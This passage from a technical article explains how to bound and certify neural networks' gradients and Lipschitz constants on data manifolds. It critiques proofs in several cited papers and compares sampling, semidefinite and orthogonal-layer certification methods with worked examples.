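With a margin of 0.5, $g=1$ and $H=5$, this radius is 0.29. It needs one gradient and a reliable value of $H$.

### How quickly the gradient can change

For smooth networks, we can calculate an upper bound on $H$ from the weights. Take a network with one hidden layer, $f(x)=\sum_i a_i\tanh(\langle w_i,x\rangle+b_i)$. The second derivative of $\tanh$ never exceeds 0.77 in size, so the second derivative of $f$ along any straight line is at most

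$$C=0.77\sum_i|a_i|\,\|w_i\|^2.$$

On a curved manifold, the tangent directions also turn as we move, so part of the gradient that was normal becomes tangent. If the normal gradient has norm at most $N$ and the reach is $\tau$, then $H\le C+N/\tau$. The linear function on the circle has $C=0$, $N=5$ and $\tau=1$, which gives the $H=5$ used above. A large normal gradient can therefore make a manifold bound much harder to check, even though the bound doesn't include it.

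ReLU networks generally have no finite $H$, so this argument gives them no upper bound, however densely the gradients are sampled.

### The sampling step in Proposition 2

Cerviño and colleagues need this covering argument for Proposition 2, which bounds the trained network's largest gradient over the whole manifold. In their preprint, they compare the network's gradient at each sample with its gradient at nearby points, and multiply the distance between the points by $G$, the constant from Assumption 3. But $G$ is for comparing two different networks, so this step needs $H$ instead.

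The inequality is also in the wrong direction. The proof requires an upper bound on the largest gradient on $M$ in terms of the sampled gradients. The inequality instead bounds the gradient at a sample by the largest gradient on $M$ plus a correction, and that bound holds even without the correction.

Both problems disappear if we assume a finite $H$ and use the covering inequality. Because the proposition bounds the squared gradient, we have to square the sum of the largest sampled gradient norm and the correction $Hr$. If the sampled gradient norms are at most 2, $H=5$ and $r=0.02$, the largest squared gradient norm is at most $(2+0.1)^2=4.41$. The proof adds its correction after squaring, which would give only $2^2+0.1=4.1$.

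The covering term appears in the last line of the proof but not in the proposition. This omission matters because in high dimensions the term shrinks much more slowly than ordinary sampling errors. Taking a hundred times as many samples reduces an error proportional to $1/\sqrt N$ to a tenth of its old value, but for $d=10$ it reduces the covering distance $r$ only to about 63%.

Cerviño and colleagues also suggest that, among networks that fit the data perfectly, the one with the smallest Lipschitz constant over the samples will probably have the smallest over the manifold. This is doubtful when samples are far apart. Suppose two samples lie on a line at $s=0$ and $s=1$, with outputs 0 and 1. The function $3s^2-2s^3$ fits both samples and has zero slope at each, but its slope reaches 1.5 halfway between them. The slope calculated from the two outputs is 1, which is closer but still too low.

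### Uncertain tangent directions

So far we have assumed that we know the tangent directions at each sample, but we usually have to estimate them from the data. If the estimated tangent space makes an angle of at most $\alpha$ with the true one, the error in the manifold gradient is at most

$$\sin\alpha\,\|\nabla f(x)\|.$$

The function $100x_2$ has an ambient gradient of norm 100, but its manifold gradient is zero for data on the line $x_2=0$. With a tangent estimate tilted by 1°, we would measure about 1.7 instead of zero. An error in the tangent estimate can also hide a real slope. If the estimate leaves out a tangent direction, perhaps because $d$ is too low, it can miss the entire manifold gradient.

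Estimating a tangent accurately from sampled points requires close neighbours. On a circle of radius 1, the line from a point to a neighbour 0.035 away is 1° off the tangent. Averaging over neighbours on both sides removes much of this error, but in ten dimensions points rarely have neighbours that close.

Both corrections are added to the estimated gradient. Suppose the largest estimated manifold gradient is 2, the ambient gradients at the samples are at most 10, and the tangents are accurate to 1°. With $H=5$ and $r=0.02$, the true manifold gradient is at most $2+0.17+0.1$, or about 2.27.

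### Estimates from random samples

CLEVER (2018), the robustness score that Goodfellow criticised, estimates the largest gradient without knowing $H$. It draws many batches of random points around an input and records the largest gradient norm in each batch. It then fits an extreme-value distribution to these maxima and uses the upper end of that distribution as its estimate of the Lipschitz constant. The estimate can be too low because it is extrapolated from the sampled points.

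Random sampling can badly underestimate the maximum slope of the logarithmic bump. With an inner radius of $10^{-6}$, the steepest slope is about 72,000, but the largest slope among 500,000 random points in the disc is typically about 60. The sample doesn't indicate where the slopes stop increasing.

We can do better on the bump by searching for steep points instead of sampling at random. Luo and colleagues describe a way to do this, using gradient ascent on the gradient norm. The bump's slope rises steadily towards its inner edge, so a search starting from an ordinary point could find that edge. Goodfellow's masked network has flat steps and narrow ramps, so the search would usually start where the gradient is zero and have no direction to follow. In both cases, the search gives only a lower bound on the maximum gradient norm.

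Averages of sampled slopes are even less informative about the worst case. When Khan and colleagues penalised stretching between images and their noisy copies, the mean stretching ratio on MNIST was 0.028, below the target of 0.032, but a quarter of the pairs still exceeded the target. On CIFAR-10 the mean was 0.081, so a certified radius calculated from the target instead of the true constant would be at least 2.5 times too large. Khan and colleagues therefore describe their robustness as empirical, not certified.

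Sampling is more useful when we need an average. Randomised smoothing replaces a classifier's score with its average over random noise added to the input. If the original score is between 0 and 1 and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the averaged score has an ambient Lipschitz constant of at most $0.4/\sigma$, however steep the original score is. We therefore need samples only to estimate the average.

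Hu and colleagues point out two drawbacks. The guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, usually below 0.1%, and certifying one image requires running the network thousands to tens of thousands of times. The guarantee also applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original one.

### Upper bounds from the weights

We can avoid sampling by calculating an upper bound from the network's weights. The simplest is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, but this is too large when the layers stretch different directions the most. Suppose one layer multiplies two coordinates by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each layer has constant 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave the input unchanged and have constant 1.

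Loose constants for the activations make this worse. Luo and colleagues correct a published constant for the sigmoid from 1 to 1/4. In a network with ten sigmoid layers, using 1 instead of 1/4 would make the product about a million times as large.

The LipSDP method gives a tighter bound by considering the layers together. For any two inputs, the change in a unit's output lies between a smallest and a largest slope times the change in its input. LipSDP combines these limits for all units in a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which certain matrices must have no negative eigenvalues.

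The amount of computation becomes a problem for large networks. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) presents a training method based on LipSDP, in which computation grows with the cube of the number of activations. For larger networks, the method projects the matrix conditions onto random low-dimensional subspaces.

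This can bring back the sampling problem, with directions instead of points. Suppose that a layer stretches one direction by a factor of 10 and leaves 999 others unchanged. Within a random ten-dimensional subspace, its largest stretch is typically only about 1.4. A certificate for the finished network therefore has to cover every direction.

### A certified bound around one input

Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, reduce the cost by splitting the large matrix condition into a sequence of small ones, so the work grows only linearly with the number of layers. They also tighten the bound by restricting it to a ball around one input. For each layer, the method does the following:

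1. Bound how quickly the input to each unit can change as the network's input changes.
2. Multiply by the ball's radius to get the range of values that can reach the unit.
3. Find the smallest and largest slope of the activation on that range.
4. Use these slopes to bound the layer's effect, and pass the result to the next layer.

For example, suppose the input to a $\tanh$ unit is 2 at the centre of the ball and can change by at most 0.5. Between 1.5 and 2.5, the slope of $\tanh$ is between 0.03 and 0.18. A global bound would have to allow a slope of 1.

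The paper's explicit formula for $\tanh$ mistakenly takes the largest slope over a range to be the slope at the end closer to zero. For the range from $-1$ to 2, this gives 0.42, but the range includes zero, where the slope is 1. The paper's general definition gives the right answer, but a program that used the explicit formula could return a bound that is too low.

Xu and Sivaranjani report speedups of several orders of magnitude over traditional semidefinite methods. Their bound approaches the exact gradient norm at the centre as the ball shrinks, but the certified radius cannot exceed the radius of the ball.

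Local bounds could also replace $H$ in the covering argument. If balls with certified bounds cover the whole manifold, the largest bound limits the manifold gradient everywhere, even for a ReLU network. But the number of balls grows with dimension just as the number of samples does.

### Orthogonal layers at scale

Another solution is to choose an architecture for which the product bound is tight. LipNeXt, a network that Hu and colleagues scaled to two billion parameters, uses orthogonal matrices. These preserve the length of every vector, so the product of their Lipschitz constants is exactly 1 and mismatched directions don't loosen the bound.

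Convolutions are harder to handle. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the image's edges preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or $-1$. Such a filter just shifts the image and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel instead of using convolutions. Without the shifts, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images falls from 85.0% to 62.2%.

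An ordinary gradient step would make the matrix non-orthogonal, so each training step multiplies it by an approximate rotation instead. The approximation errors build up, so once per pass through the data the algorithm replaces each matrix with the closest orthogonal one. LipNeXt's main version has 32 blocks that each multiply by three orthogonal matrices. If all 96 matrices had norm 1.001 instead of 1, the network's Lipschitz constant could be 1.10, and the true certified radii could be 9% smaller.

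The table shows results on ImageNet. LiResNet and BRONet are earlier Lipschitz networks, and the radii are Euclidean.

| Network | Parameters | Radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 36/255 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet, extra generated images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
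| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |

Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt model for each radius. At the smaller radius, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only half a point above BRONet's, although LipNeXt is about 23 times as large. However, BRONet had the advantage of extra training images.

Enlarging a model without adding training data can lower its certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised accuracy on unaltered images from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on a small dataset. With generated training images and 512 million parameters, accuracy on unaltered images rose to 92.7% and certified accuracy to 55.8%.

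These certified accuracies are not comparable with the AutoAttack results for ImageNet. Changing all 150,528 numbers in an image by 4/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of 6.1. A certificate of radius 1 covers every attack within a per-number limit only if that limit is about 0.66/255 or less.

### Why approximation error drops out

If $K$ is an upper bound on the trained network's ambient gradient, the network's manifold gradient is also at most $K$. This certificate doesn't involve the ideal function, so the gradient error $\nu_1$, the duality gap and the errors from finite data don't affect it. A poor approximation can still cause wrong labels or small margins, but we can measure both on test data.

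Certification methods give a looser bound or require a more restricted architecture. In the earlier example, a network with output 0.57 and gradient bound $L+\nu_1=2.4$ had a certified radius of 0.238. If a certification method returned $K=3$, the radius would be only 0.19. But to use the bound of 2.4 we would have to know $\nu_1$, and therefore the ideal function, while $K$ depends only on the network's weights.

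On the horseshoe, the ambient constant of 62 certifies a radius of about 0.05 at a tip. This is half the width of the gap, so the certificate is tight for perturbations in arbitrary directions. It is loose only for movement along the arc, where the decision is stable for a distance of 3.09.

We can certify the manifold gradient more directly if we know a map from $d$ coordinates onto $M$. For a flat manifold, the map is $t\mapsto Ut+c$, where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit tangent vectors. Adding this map as a first layer restricts the network to $M$, so any upper bound on the combined network's gradient also bounds the manifold gradient. For $f(x_1,x_2)=1000x_2$ on the line $x_2=0$, the combined function is zero, and the bound falls from 1,000 to 0.

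On the horseshoe, the map would be $t\mapsto(\cos t,\sin t)$, and we could bound the combined function on short intervals of $t$. For images, we could use a trained generator as the map, but the certificate would then cover only images the generator can produce. We would also have to measure distances in the generator's input space unless we knew how much the generator stretches them.
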